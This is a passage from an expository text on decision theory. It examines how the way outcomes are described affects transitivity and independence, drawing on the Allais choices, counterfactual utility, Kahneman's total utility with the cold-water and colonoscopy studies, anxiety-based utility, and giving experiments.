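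The hedonist's rule treats the first and third rows as the same outcome. Maurice still thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains, even if he will forget doing so. So even with the pill available, he prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. Under the rule, these preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

Now suppose Maurice has a brother with the same tastes, except that he minds only feeling like a coward. With the pill, he can turn down the mountains and feel no shame. He prefers home to both trips and Rome to mountaineering, so his preferences don't form a cycle. Caring about one's conduct looks incoherent here, and caring about one's feelings does not, only because of the rule. If we include being a coward in the description of the outcomes, both brothers have transitive preferences.

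The hedonist's rule, like Broome's, has two versions. We can count outcomes that feel the same as one outcome, or list them separately and require the agent to be indifferent between them. The second version is experience-indifference, the premise the hedonist needed in the forest case. The first has the same effect, but it looks like a choice about how to list outcomes.

The opposite rule would be just as unfair to the brother. Suppose an avalanche warning makes mountaineering foolish. Staying at home would no longer be cowardly, but the brother would still feel like a coward, so he would rather go. If we distinguish outcomes only by whether he *is* a coward, his two ways of staying at home count as one outcome, and his preferences become cyclic.

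The hedonist could still defend the rule as a claim about value. On Broome's approach, he would have to show that only feelings affect how good an outcome is. But Broome starts from the fact that staying at home is cowardly, and treats the feeling of silliness as a doubtful justifier. On Mamou's approach, the list has to include whatever Maurice cares about, and he cares whether he is a coward. In Mamou's version of the story, Maurice doesn't want to look like a coward, which is a different concern because it depends on what other people think. Filipović's coarse outcomes don't help the hedonist either. They ignore what the agent turned down, but whether a forest stands doesn't depend on that, and Filipović allows that a stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are different outcomes.

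### The Allais choices

Splitting matters for independence as well as transitivity. The best-known violations of independence come from choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky reported a simple version with two problems:

- **Problem 1:** an 80% chance of $4,000, or $3,000 for certain. Most people chose the certain $3,000.
- **Problem 2:** a 20% chance of $4,000, or a 25% chance of $3,000. Most people chose the chance of $4,000.

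With the utility of getting nothing set at 0, the first choice implies that u(3000) > 0.8u(4000). The second implies that 0.2u(4000) > 0.25u(3000), and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.8u(4000) > u(3000). No utilities can satisfy both. The choices violate independence because each option in Problem 2 is a 25% chance of playing the corresponding option in Problem 1 and a 75% chance of nothing.

Another pair of problems is closer to Allais's original. Megiddo (2011), in *Reexamination of Allais' Paradox, Prospect Theory, and Expected Utility Theory*, reports that 82% of people preferred a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the experimenters removed a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, 83% preferred a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.

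Savage made choices that violated his theory when he first met Allais's problems. According to *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020), he then convinced himself that he had made an error. Megiddo prefers to keep the choices and distinguish between getting nothing in Problem 1 and getting nothing in Problem 2. Someone who gets nothing in Problem 1 has missed a sum they could have had for certain, or at least had an 80% chance of winning, and will be very disappointed. In Problem 2 they expected to get nothing anyway. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears.

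Megiddo's reasons for splitting outcomes are mostly about feelings. In one example, you can quit a game and get nothing, or let someone toss a coin. Before you see how the coin landed, you can either quit, still with nothing, or bet, winning $100 on heads and losing $100 on tails. If you quit after the toss, you will regret not betting if you later learn that the coin landed heads, and be glad if it landed tails. If you quit at the start, you will never know what would have happened. Megiddo concludes that these are three different ways of getting nothing, and that every end point of a decision tree should count as a separate outcome.

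That conclusion goes further than differences in feeling require. If you quit after the toss and never learned how the coin landed, heads and tails would feel the same, but they would still be separate end points. So Megiddo's rule allows someone to care how the coin landed even if they never find out.

The rule also brings back the problem of impossible options. Megiddo lets the description of an outcome include how likely it was, as in "getting nothing when the chance of that was 20%". The theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over such outcomes, including one that gives this outcome a 50% chance, even though the outcome is described as having had a 20% chance. Megiddo notes that if we require the axioms only for lotteries without such contradictions, the utilities may no longer be unique.

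### Outcomes that include what would have happened

Economists have also explained the Allais choices by *regret theory*, according to which people care how their result compares with what another option would have given them. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) includes this idea in a general theory of preferences about what would have happened. In this theory, an outcome lists the option the agent chose and the result that each available option would have had. A *counterfactual utility* is a utility function on outcomes described this way.

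For regret they use a formula from the economist David Bell. If the agent gets y and the other option would have given z, the utility is

y + f(y − z), where f(r) = 1 − e^(−λr) and λ is a positive number.

When the agent does better than it would have with the other option, f adds a little, but never more than 1. When it does worse, f subtracts an amount that grows very quickly with the size of the loss. If the lotteries are independent, the formula predicts both common choices for any λ of at least 0.003.

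If outcomes are described only as sums of money, these preferences violate independence, because both options in Problem 2 include the same 75% chance of nothing. That chance is no longer the same once the descriptions include what the other bet would have paid. Under one option, it includes cases where the agent gets nothing but the other bet would have paid $3,000. Under the other, it includes cases where the agent gets nothing but the other bet would have paid $4,000. Independence requires the agent to ignore a part that both options share, and these options no longer share one.

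The longer descriptions can remove cycles as well. Koch and colleagues consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- **a** gives 2, 4 or 9.
- **b** gives 1, 6 or 8.
- **c** gives 3, 5 or 7.

Options a, b and c all average 5. Suppose an agent cares only about getting more than the other option would have given. In independent draws, a beats b in five of the nine combinations, b beats c in five, and c beats a in five. The agent therefore prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. When the description of each outcome also includes what the rejected option would have given, the agent is indifferent between choosing a over b, b over c, and c over a, and prefers each of these to any of the three opposite choices, so there is no cycle.

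This is the same kind of splitting that made Herb's preferences coherent, and the proof that these preferences are coherent applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to longer descriptions. But the theory isn't empty, because this agent's utilities depend only on which prize is larger, while Herb's could depend on the companies' names in any way at all. If we know how an agent values each combination of an actual and a forgone prize, and how the results of any two lotteries are correlated, we can work out how it must choose between them.

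The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil think counterfactual utilities can give absurd advice. In their example, you must play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The riskier gun gives you a 5/6 chance of survival and the safer one 6/7. Your utility is 1 if you choose the riskier gun and survive when the safer one would have killed you. It is ½ if you choose the safer gun and survive when the riskier one would have killed you, and 0 in every other case.

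If the guns are independent, you would survive the riskier gun but not the safer one with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the safer gun but not the riskier one with probability 6/7 × 1/6 = 6/42. The safer gun therefore has an expected utility of ½ × 6/42 = 3/42, and the riskier gun has 5/42. The safer gun's expected utility is 1/21 lower, so you should choose the gun more likely to kill you.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers make sense for a judge who can release people before trial or impose cash bail. Suppose 5/6 of people would not be rearrested if released, and 6/7 would not be if given bail. If each person's results under the two options are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 6/42 of people (about 14%) and causes one for 5/42 (about 12%). A judge who thinks it twice as bad to cause a rearrest as to fail to prevent one would release people, even though slightly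 more of them would be rearrested. We may disagree with this judge, but the judge's preferences are coherent. The preferences in the roulette case are coherent too, but they seem absurd because they give no weight to staying alive when both guns would have spared you.

The figure of −1/21 depends on the assumption of independence. If the safer gun would kill you only in cases where the riskier one would too, there would be no cases where only the riskier gun would spare you. The probability that only the safer gun would spare you would be 1/6 − 1/7 = 1/42, and the difference would become +1/84 in favour of the safer gun. Nobody can observe what both guns would have done to the same person, so we could never determine from survival data which assumption is right. Critics regard this as a serious practical objection to counterfactual utilities. The problem is one of evidence, much like the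 conservationist's difficulty in checking on a distant forest, and it doesn't make the preferences incoherent.

Koch and colleagues have to add a fifth axiom to get back to ordinary utilities. Roughly, it requires the agent to be indifferent between two situations if the agent makes the same choice in both and the actual results have the same probabilities, whatever the other options would have led to. Like experience-indifference, it requires the agent to ignore a certain kind of difference between outcomes, and it doesn't follow from the other four axioms.

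### Regret as a feeling and regret as a fact

Bell's formula for utility in regret theory contains only the two payoffs, what the agent receives and what the other option would have paid. It gives the same utility whether or not the agent ever learns the second payoff, so regret theory need not explain the Allais choices by how people expect to feel. Koch and colleagues do introduce regret as something a person "experiences", and on that reading the theory might seem to support the hedonist.

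We can compare this with a version in which only felt regret counts. Suppose that people learn the result of the lottery they chose but not the result of the other one, and that a forgone payoff they don't know about adds nothing to their utility. In Problem 1, someone who gambles and loses still knows that they could have had $3,000, because it was certain. With λ at 0.003, the two versions give these expected utilities:

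| Option | Average payoff | Forgone payoff counts as a fact | Only felt regret counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,200 | 1,580 | 1,580 |
| $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 2,985 | 3,000 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 800 | −820 | 800 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 750 | −23,664 | 750 |

Both versions predict that people will choose the certain $3,000 in Problem 1 and the chance of $4,000 in Problem 2. We therefore can't tell from the Allais choices whether people mind feeling regret or mind having chosen the option that turned out worse. With this λ, the formula also makes a 25% chance of $3,000 as bad as losing more than $23,000 with nothing to regret, which is a reason not to take it too literally.

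A different experiment could separate the two versions. Suppose you have chosen the 20% chance of $4,000, and the experimenter is about to open a sealed envelope containing the result of the other bet. If you mind only the feeling of regret, you have a reason to pay the experimenter to burn the envelope. If you mind the fact of what you turned down, burning it doesn't help, because you would still have turned it down. Many people probably mind both, and we could represent their preferences by including what they learn in the description of the outcome. The axioms allow all three kinds of preference.

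In the other two examples, the concern is hard to treat as a feeling at all. Someone who survives the roulette game cannot know whether the other gun would have killed them, so their relief would be the same either way, but the utility in the example is different. Neither the judge nor the people on bail will ever find out which of those people would have stayed out of trouble if released.

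## Feelings as outcomes in two economic theories

Someone who pays an experimenter to burn an unopened envelope is buying peace of mind, and a theory can represent that purchase only if its outcomes include feelings. At least two economic theories include them. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin rank stretches of experience by how pleasant they are, without using lotteries. In a 2001 theory, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries but include feelings among the prizes.

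### Instant, remembered and total utility

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from *experienced utility*, its pleasantness or unpleasantness. Suppose a patient reports her pain every minute during a medical procedure, and an hour later says how bad the whole procedure was. Her reports during the procedure measure *instant utility*, how good or bad she feels at that moment, and her later judgment measures *remembered utility*. *Total utility* is how good or bad the procedure was overall. She doesn't report it; we calculate it from her instant utilities, using the theory's axioms.

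Kahneman and colleagues argue that private feelings can be measured, despite the old complaint that they can't, because psychologists already measure loudness and warmth, which are private too. Their theory also needs a neutral point, neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They compare it to putting one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other. Eventually both hands have the same neutral feeling, neither hot nor cold, even though the water temperatures differ.

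### How the axioms lead to a sum

A *utility profile* gives the instant utility at every moment of an episode, and we can join two profiles end to end. The theory has three main axioms:

1. Joining a neutral profile to another profile does not change its total utility.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers total utility.
3. Replacing one part of a joined profile with a part that has higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.

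Kahneman and colleagues also assume that total utility ranks all profiles completely, transitively and continuously. They prove that the axioms hold if and only if there is a function v, which never falls as instant utility rises and has v(0) = 0, such that total utility ranks profiles by

∫ v(f(t)) dt,

where f(t) is the instant utility at time t. Like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, this is a representation theorem, and its third axiom resembles independence, because it lets us ignore any part that two episodes share.

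The proof cuts the longest possible episode into equal slices. By the third axiom, what happens in one slice doesn't affect how we should rank the possibilities for the others. It follows from a theorem of the economist W. M. Gorman that each slice has its own function and that whole episodes are ranked by the sum of these functions. By the first axiom, a minute of pain followed by an hour of neutral feeling has the same total utility as the hour followed by the minute, so the functions are identical. By the second axiom, the function never falls as instant utility rises. As the slices get thinner, the sum becomes an integral.

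Suppose a short treatment is two minutes at −8, and a long treatment is the same two minutes followed by one minute at −4. Adding a neutral minute to the short treatment does not change its total utility. Replacing that minute with a worse one, at −4, gives the long treatment. So the long treatment has lower total utility, whatever the exact shape of v.

Other comparisons depend on v. The reports may show only that −8 feels worse than −4, not how much worse, so we can't conclude that one minute at −8 is better than three minutes at −4 just because −8 is higher than −12. Suppose one minute at −8 is exactly as bad as four minutes at −4. We can then set v(−4) = −1 and v(−8) = −4, so the single minute totals −4 and the three minutes total −3, which makes the single minute worse. This method uses duration to measure v, as the standard gamble uses probability to measure utility. Since zero has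 to be the neutral feeling, it makes sense to call one pain four times as bad as another, although it made no sense to say that tea had twice the utility of chocolate.

A fourth axiom makes v unnecessary. Under this axiom, raising instant utility by the same amount, for the same length of time, in each of two profiles doesn't change their order. Easing a pain from −8 to −7 for a minute must then be worth as much as easing one from −4 to −3, so we can add up the reported numbers as they stand.

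### A value judgment before the theorem

None of this commits Kahneman and colleagues to hedonism. They say their analysis applies where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", which they say is true of some human outcomes but not all. They suggest that total utility could be the aim of a benevolent social planner, or a standard for judging past episodes correctly, as grammar is for speech.

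In the forest case, good news and false comfort produce the same utility profile, so they have the same total utility. The conservationist can agree with that and still prefer good news, because she never set out to maximise total utility. The mourner can likewise agree that grief has low total utility and choose it anyway. If we read the axioms of total utility theory as rules for preferences, the mourner's preferences violate the second, since a happier moment makes an episode less attractive to someone who wants to grieve, but they still satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Using the theory of total utility to advise people what to choose requires making the value judgment first.

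The theorem ranks episodes and not lotteries over episodes, so even someone who accepts it needs a further rule for gambles. The hedonist who stayed at home because his utility was the square root of his pleasure could accept everything Kahneman and colleagues say about totals.

### Choosing the more painful episode

Kahneman and colleagues introduce their distinction with a case suggested by Paul Romer. A patient with profound amnesia has two toasters. One gives him a painful electric shock when he takes out the toast, but he forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the two. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

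His indifference breaks no axiom. It also doesn't show that he cares about anything besides his own comfort, since he would presumably avoid the left toaster if he knew about the shock. He may be a hedonist who lacks that information, whereas the conservationist knows exactly how she will feel and chooses the forest anyway.

People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In several experiments, they judged an episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its end, and gave little weight to how long it lasted. This pattern is known as the *peak-end rule*, and it reverses the ranking of the two treatments above.

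| Treatment | Total | Average of worst moment and end |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes at −8 | −16 | −8 |
| Two minutes at −8, one at −4 | −20 | −6 |

*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) describes an experiment much like this. Subjects held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found painful. They then chose which trial to repeat. According to Kahneman and colleagues, 22 of the 32 people in the main experiment chose the longer one. Of the 21 whose pain had clearly eased towards the end, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11.

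The subjects in the cold-water experiment did not want more pain. They all pulled their hands out as soon as they could, and in unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always picked the short one. So the subjects were probably misled by memory, much as the man with the toasters was misled by forgetting. Their choices are good evidence that people can fail to maximise pleasure, but not that they value something else. The episodes were also short, and the subjects had nothing to do but endure them.

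In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital to ordinary care or to a longer procedure with a milder ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Staff opened a sealed envelope with the assignment only when the instrument had reached its furthest point, so that the assignment couldn't influence the earlier stages, and patients never learned which version they had. Patients rated their pain every minute and judged the whole procedure afterwards. The researchers then used billing records to see who came back for another colonoscopy over the next several years.

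| | Ordinary (345 patients) | Longer ending (337 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it worst of eight bad experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The longer, milder ending modestly improved people's memories of the procedure. Its effect on their behaviour is less certain, because the unadjusted difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the longer ending, with a plausible range of 2% to 96%. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) reports that return rates were significantly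 higher, but this is true only of the adjusted figure.

The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people choose more pain over less. Each patient had only one version of the procedure, so nobody chose between them. The group that remembered the procedure more favorably also had not clearly suffered more. Average pain multiplied by duration was about 99 for ordinary care and 97 for the longer procedure. The extra minutes presumably added some discomfort, but it was small compared with the ordinary variation between patients.

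### Objections to adding up moments

Later critics have questioned whether the axioms give the right way to add up experience. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, objects to *separability*, the assumption that the value of one part of an episode doesn't depend on the others. If John plays football and then has a beer, his enjoyment is 6 for the game and 7 for the beer, a total of 13. Reversing the order lowers the total to 2, because he enjoys the beer less (5) and feels ill on the pitch (−3).

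Kahneman and colleagues accept that the value of an activity can depend on what came before it. In their example, whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether John spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. But they apply separability to feelings, and John's feelings differ in the two cases. The axioms require only that a feeling rated 6 followed by one rated 7 be as good as a 7 followed by a 6. Someone might still reject this and prefer a life that improves to one that declines through the same feelings in reverse. The axioms exclude this preference without giving an argument against it.

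Mitrouchev also questions *time neutrality*, which gives equal weight to equal feelings whenever they occur. A man might give less weight to his dreary mornings than to his evenings at home with his cat because he cares more about the evenings. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended time neutrality by imagining someone who is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer more pain. Mitrouchev wonders whether a preference always needs a reason, the question that divided Humeans and their opponents over Maurice. Parfit's character could rank lotteries over painful weeks without violating von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so time neutrality needs a separate defence.

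One number may also not be able to record everything that matters about a moment. The axioms require instant utility to include all the effects of memory and anticipation, and to place every feeling on a single scale from bad to good. Mitrouchev asks what number we should give to eating chocolate while sad. He also worries that the neutral point will move. For example, someone who grows rich enough for caviar may stop enjoying tuna. That case looks less troubling, because tuna could give her less pleasure than before. The greater danger is that she starts giving a different number to the same feeling, because then we can no longer add her reports together.

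Kahneman lost confidence in total utility as a goal. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said he had gradually become convinced that people want to be satisfied when they look back on their lives more than they want to be happy from moment to moment. Mitrouchev suggests using remembered utility as the standard instead. By that standard, the people who chose the longer cold-water trial may have chosen well.

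Part of this disagreement disappears if we count the pleasure of remembering. A good memory of a holiday produces pleasant moments for years, and these already belong in the total. The remaining question is whether a memory matters apart from the pleasure it gives. Doctors face this question in practice when they can improve a patient's memory of a procedure by prolonging her discomfort. Armitage argues that doing this without telling her fails to respect her autonomy, and that telling her might spoil the effect. Better measurements of pain would not settle whether doctors should do it.

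Mitrouchev also thinks the evidence that choices and experience diverge is thin. He cites a 2017 comparison of British households by Akay and colleagues, in which most people's choices were consistent with maximising the well-being they reported. That limits how common the mistakes are likely to be in everyday life. We still can't tell from it what people were aiming at, for the same reason that we can't tell from everyday choices whether someone is a conservationist or a hedonist.

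The theorem holds despite the objections. If total utility satisfies the axioms, it is a sum. Someone who rejects time neutrality or separability needs a different formula for the value of an episode. None of the objections gives a reason to think that coherence requires people to maximise either the sum or its replacement.

### Hope and fear as part of the prize

Caplin and Leahy's *psychological expected utility theory* concerns feelings people have while waiting to learn what will happen, such as anxiety, dread, curiosity and pleasant anticipation. These feelings come before the physical result, so a list of physical prizes leaves them out. In *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, Caplin (2011) describes the remedy as replacing objective prizes with subjective ones and adding a rule for which situations produce which feelings. He calls the independence axiom (also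 known as substitution) "as reasonable as ever".

In a simplified version that Caplin uses in his lectures, a prize is a pair (p, θ). Here p is the probability the person gave to a good state A while waiting, and θ is the state that turned out to be true, either A or a bad state B. For example, the prize (0.5, A) means having given A a 50% chance and then getting it. If someone's ranking of lotteries over such pairs satisfies the axioms, the theorem gives each pair a utility u(p, θ).

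Suppose B is an incurable disease that will begin in ten years, and A is staying healthy. Caplin gives the utilities

u(p, A) = αp + (1 − α) and u(p, B) = βp.

The number α measures how much it matters to have been hopeful if you turn out to be healthy, and β how much it matters if you turn out to be ill. When the belief matches the real chance, the expected utility of living with a chance p of health is

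p·u(p, A) + (1 − p)·u(p, B) = Δp² + (1 − Δ)p, where Δ = α − β.

A free test that is equally likely to raise or lower p by δ leaves p unchanged on average but raises the average of p² by δ². It therefore changes expected utility by Δδ². People should take the test if α is greater than β and refuse it if β is greater.

Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.6 and the chance of health is 50%. Without the test, a person gets 0.9 if healthy and 0.3 if ill, an average of 0.6. With a conclusive test, the person gets 1 if healthy and 0 if ill, an average of 0.5. This person refuses the test, and would refuse even if offered a small payment to take it, because years of hope are worth a lot to someone who will fall ill.

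If the only prizes were health and disease, the refusal would make no sense. The patient has a 50% chance of an unpreventable illness with or without the test, so the two options would be the same lottery, and no one can strictly prefer a lottery to itself. A list of physical facts leaves out the patient's hopes, just as the list of experiences in the two-button example left out the only thing the conservationist cared about.

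Caplin's prizes can also represent the forest case, whose four outcomes are pairs of a belief and a fact, with p equal to 1 or 0. If A is the forest's survival, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2 give the mixed agent's utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. The limiting cases are the conservationist, with α and β both 0, and the hedonist, with both equal to 1. A patient cares about the disease at least partly because of how it will feel, but the same formula works for someone who cares about a fact they will never experience. So even a theory designed for feelings can represent world-directed preferences.

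### Why anticipation changes plans

Caplin says that psychological expected utility generally produces *time inconsistency*, meaning that people plan to do one thing and later prefer another. Suppose that on Monday an investor has to plan what to do on Friday. He can take $40 for certain, or a gamble with an equal chance of $100 or nothing. His utility is the number of dollars he gets, minus 15 if he spends the week anxious about the result.

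On Monday, the safe plan is worth 40 and the gamble is worth 50 − 15 = 35, so he plans to take the $40. By Friday, his choice can no longer change how he felt during the week. The gamble is now worth 50 to him and the $40 is still worth 40, so he gambles. If he foresees this on Monday, he will be anxious all week despite his safe plan, so he would pay up to $5 on Monday to bind himself to it.

His ranking satisfies the axioms on both Monday and Friday, even though it changes in between. The axioms only govern how his preferences fit together at one time, and the feelings that were ahead of him on Monday are over by Friday. If we list only sums of money as outcomes, he seems to pay $5 to lose an option he will want, but if we also list his feelings, he is paying for a calm week.

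The same investor would also appear to violate independence. Suppose he now has only a 50% chance of receiving the option he chooses and otherwise gets nothing, so his choice on Monday is between a 50% chance of $40 and a 25% chance of $100. Both make him anxious, so the first is worth 20 − 15 = 5 and the second 25 − 15 = 10. He prefers the second, although he preferred a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. This is the Allais pattern. Splitting the outcomes removes this violation too, because "$40 after a calm week" and "$40 after an anxious week" have different utilities for him.

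Feelings can also explain why a frightening health warning sometimes backfires. Caplin adapts an idea of Kim Witte's and treats fear as the size of a danger multiplied by the attention someone pays to it. Suppose that taking a precaution makes people think about a disease 50% more. If it cuts their risk from 20% to 15%, their fear rises by an eighth, because 1.5 × 15 is 22.5. If it cuts the risk to 5%, their fear falls by more than half. A more intense warning multiplies fear whether or not they take the precaution, so it encourages the effective precaution and discourages the weak one. Someone who refuses an easy precaution to avoid the added fear may look irrational to a doctor who considers only the risk.

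Like Savage's theory, this one requires preferences over some strange options. One of Caplin's lotteries gives someone a 90% chance of A while they believe the chance is 50%. Nobody could knowingly choose that for themselves, though a doctor who withheld a test result could arrange it for a patient. Caplin treats preferences over such lotteries as thought experiments in the spirit of Savage.

It also faces Broome's emptiness problem, since an economist could explain any odd choice by adding a feeling to the outcomes. Caplin says he became "obsessed with testability" and lists self-reports, physiological measurements and records of how people spend their time as possible evidence about feelings. We could more easily test the hypothesis that the investor is anxious if we could also measure how well he slept that week.

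## Giving experiments and consistent choices about other people's money

The amount of money someone gives away is easier to measure than an investor's anxiety, and economists have used it to test whether people who give to strangers do so consistently. Most do, but people who are equally consistent may want quite different things.

### Dividing tokens at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 volunteers from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. In one question, the subject had 60 tokens, each worth 10 cents if kept and 20 cents to the other student if given away. Other questions changed these values, so the cost of giving the other student a dollar ranged from 25 cents to $4. Most subjects answered eight questions and 34 answered eleven. The experimenters then picked one of each subject's answers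 at random and paid both students accordingly.

GARP is the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. If someone chooses A from a budget that also allowed B, A is directly revealed preferred to B. A chain of such choices can also link A to B indirectly. GARP requires that someone who has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or indirectly, never choose B from a budget with more than enough money for A.

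Two questions show how this works. In each, a subject divides 60 tokens between themselves and another person. Giving is cheap in the first, where a token is worth 10 cents if held and 20 cents if passed, and expensive in the second, where those values are reversed. The table shows what four possible subjects would leave for themselves and for the other person.

| Subject | Giving is cheap (self, other) | Giving is expensive (self, other) |
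|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | $6, $0 | $12, $0 |
| Equalizes | $4, $4 | $4, $4 |
| Maximizes the total | $0, $12 | $12, $0 |
| Violates GARP | $5, $2 | $2, $5 |

The second subject consistently makes the two payoffs equal, so she passes 20 tokens when giving is cheap and 40 when it is expensive.

The fourth subject is inconsistent, because no ranking of the payoffs fits both his choices if he prefers both people to have more. When giving was cheap, he chose $5 for himself and $2 for the other person. When it was expensive, he chose $2 for himself and $5 for the other person. In the first case he could have had $3 and $6, which gives both people more than his second choice, so he prefers his first choice to his second. In the second case he could have had $6 and $3, which gives both people more than his first choice, so he also prefers his second choice to his first.

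In the experiment, 18 of the 176 subjects violated GARP at least once. For 14 of them, an arbitrarily small change to their choices would have removed every violation. Andreoni and Miller measure how serious a violation is by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove it. The fourth subject in the table would need a cut of 25%. Only three real subjects needed a cut of more than 5%, and the largest was 17%.

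Passing is informative because most people choosing at random would fail. In a computer simulation of such people, 78% violated GARP on the eight questions and 95% on the eleven.

The consistent subjects differed in how much they gave. Forty kept everything, 25 always equalized the payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more money for them, which maximized the total payoff. If the other subjects are grouped with the pattern they came closest to, 47% of all subjects fall under keeping everything, 30% under equalizing payoffs, and 22% under maximizing the total. The 40 who kept everything were not necessarily hedonists, since they could have donated the money to protect a forest instead of spending it on a massage.

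The 34 subjects who answered eleven questions also faced a choice that could reveal jealousy. In one version, the subject had 10 tokens, the other person had 130, and the subject chose the value of every token, from 0 to 10 cents. At 10 cents, the subject would get $1 and the other person $13. At 6 cents, they would get 60 cents and $7.80. Eight subjects chose less than the maximum in at least one question of this kind, giving up money to reduce someone else's. Because these subjects don't always prefer both people to have more, the ordinary consistency test doesn't suit them. Four of the eight were still consistent on a modified test, which suggests that spiteful preferences can be as consistent as generous ones.

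In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) collected much richer data on each person by showing subjects the possible payoffs on a graph. They also tested for consistency and worked out each person's preferences, which again differed widely. In a further experiment, subjects divided money among themselves and two other people. This separates how much someone gives from how they weigh one recipient against another. In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of Andreoni and Miller's work, Eckel (2021) credits them with establishing that people respond to the price of giving, and to the amount they have available to give, much as they respond to prices and budgets when they buy things.

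Andreoni and Miller conclude that "altruism is rational". They begin their paper by asking whether altruistic behaviour is "indeed self-interested", by which they mean whether a well-behaved preference ordering can describe it. In that sense, someone who consistently gives away every token is self-interested. As with "utility", a reader who takes "self-interested" in its everyday sense could mistake a finding about consistency for one about selfishness.

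### What the test leaves out

The options in these experiments are all sure payoffs, not gambles. GARP is a counterpart of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choice without risk, so passing it does not show that someone satisfies those axioms. It tests roughly whether a complete and transitive ranking could explain someone's choices among sure payoffs, but it does not test independence or continuity.

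Choices without risk don't show how strong the preferences are, just as the ranking of tea, coffee and milk didn't. The equalizer's answers fit a utility equal to the smaller of the two payoffs, or to the square of that payoff. With the first utility, she would take $4 each for certain over an even chance of $7 each or nothing, and with the second she would take the gamble.

Risk does enter through the method of payment, since only one randomly chosen answer counts. Treating each answer as a separate choice assumes that it isn't affected by the chance of being paid for a different one. Independence would guarantee this, so the experimenters rely on something like that axiom without testing it.

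Cavagnaro, Yang and Regenwetter (2024), in *Choose for others as you would choose for yourself?*, did use lotteries. Their 20 participants chose repeatedly between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $28 and an 11/24 chance of $22.40, for themselves, a close friend or a stranger. Two of each participant's choices led to real payments. Nearly everyone's choices fitted transitive preferences, whoever the money was for, although very few people seemed to have the same ranking for all three recipients. The lotteries bring this study closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, but it again tests only transitivity, and nobody had to give up their own money to help someone else.

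### Tossing a coin for someone else's money

Independence implies that a coin toss between two outcomes can't be better than both. Suppose x is at least as good as y. Mixing each with a half chance of x must preserve the ranking, so x for certain is at least as good as an even chance of x or y. An agent can be indifferent between x and the toss, but can't prefer the toss.

Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013), in *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, gave people three options: more money for themselves, less money for themselves and more for someone else, or a coin toss between the two. 28% chose to give and another 28% chose the coin toss. When the second option was less money and a coffee mug, only 6% chose the coin toss.

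Some of the people who tossed the coin might have been indifferent, but the results were similar when tossing it cost money. They were also similar when the recipient was a charity that knew nothing about the choice, so wanting to look good to the recipient can't be the whole explanation. Sandroni and colleagues suggest that people may value a fair procedure, or want to give the other person a fair chance. They report a proof by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine that caring about fair chances conflicts with independence.

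Concern for others need not make people incoherent, though a hedonist might point out that the people choosing between money and a mug did much better. The conflict depends on listing only payoffs as outcomes. Suppose a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If "Ben gets the treat" covers both ways he could get it, she violates independence. If we treat getting it by a fair toss and getting it because she picked him as different outcomes, we can represent her preference by giving the first a higher utility.

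This is the same defense that worked for Maurice, and it has the same problems. We need a reason to allow the distinction, and the theorem requires her to rank impossible options, such as one in which Ben is certain to win a fair toss.

The contrast between money and mugs may not be general either. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizable fraction of people randomized in every kind of problem they studied, even when one option was plainly better. If people often randomize for reasons unrelated to fairness, we can't assume that those who tossed a coin over a stranger's money did it for the stranger's sake. Even in Sandroni and colleagues' experiment, as many people gave the money outright as tossed the coin.

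### Two reasons to give the same amount

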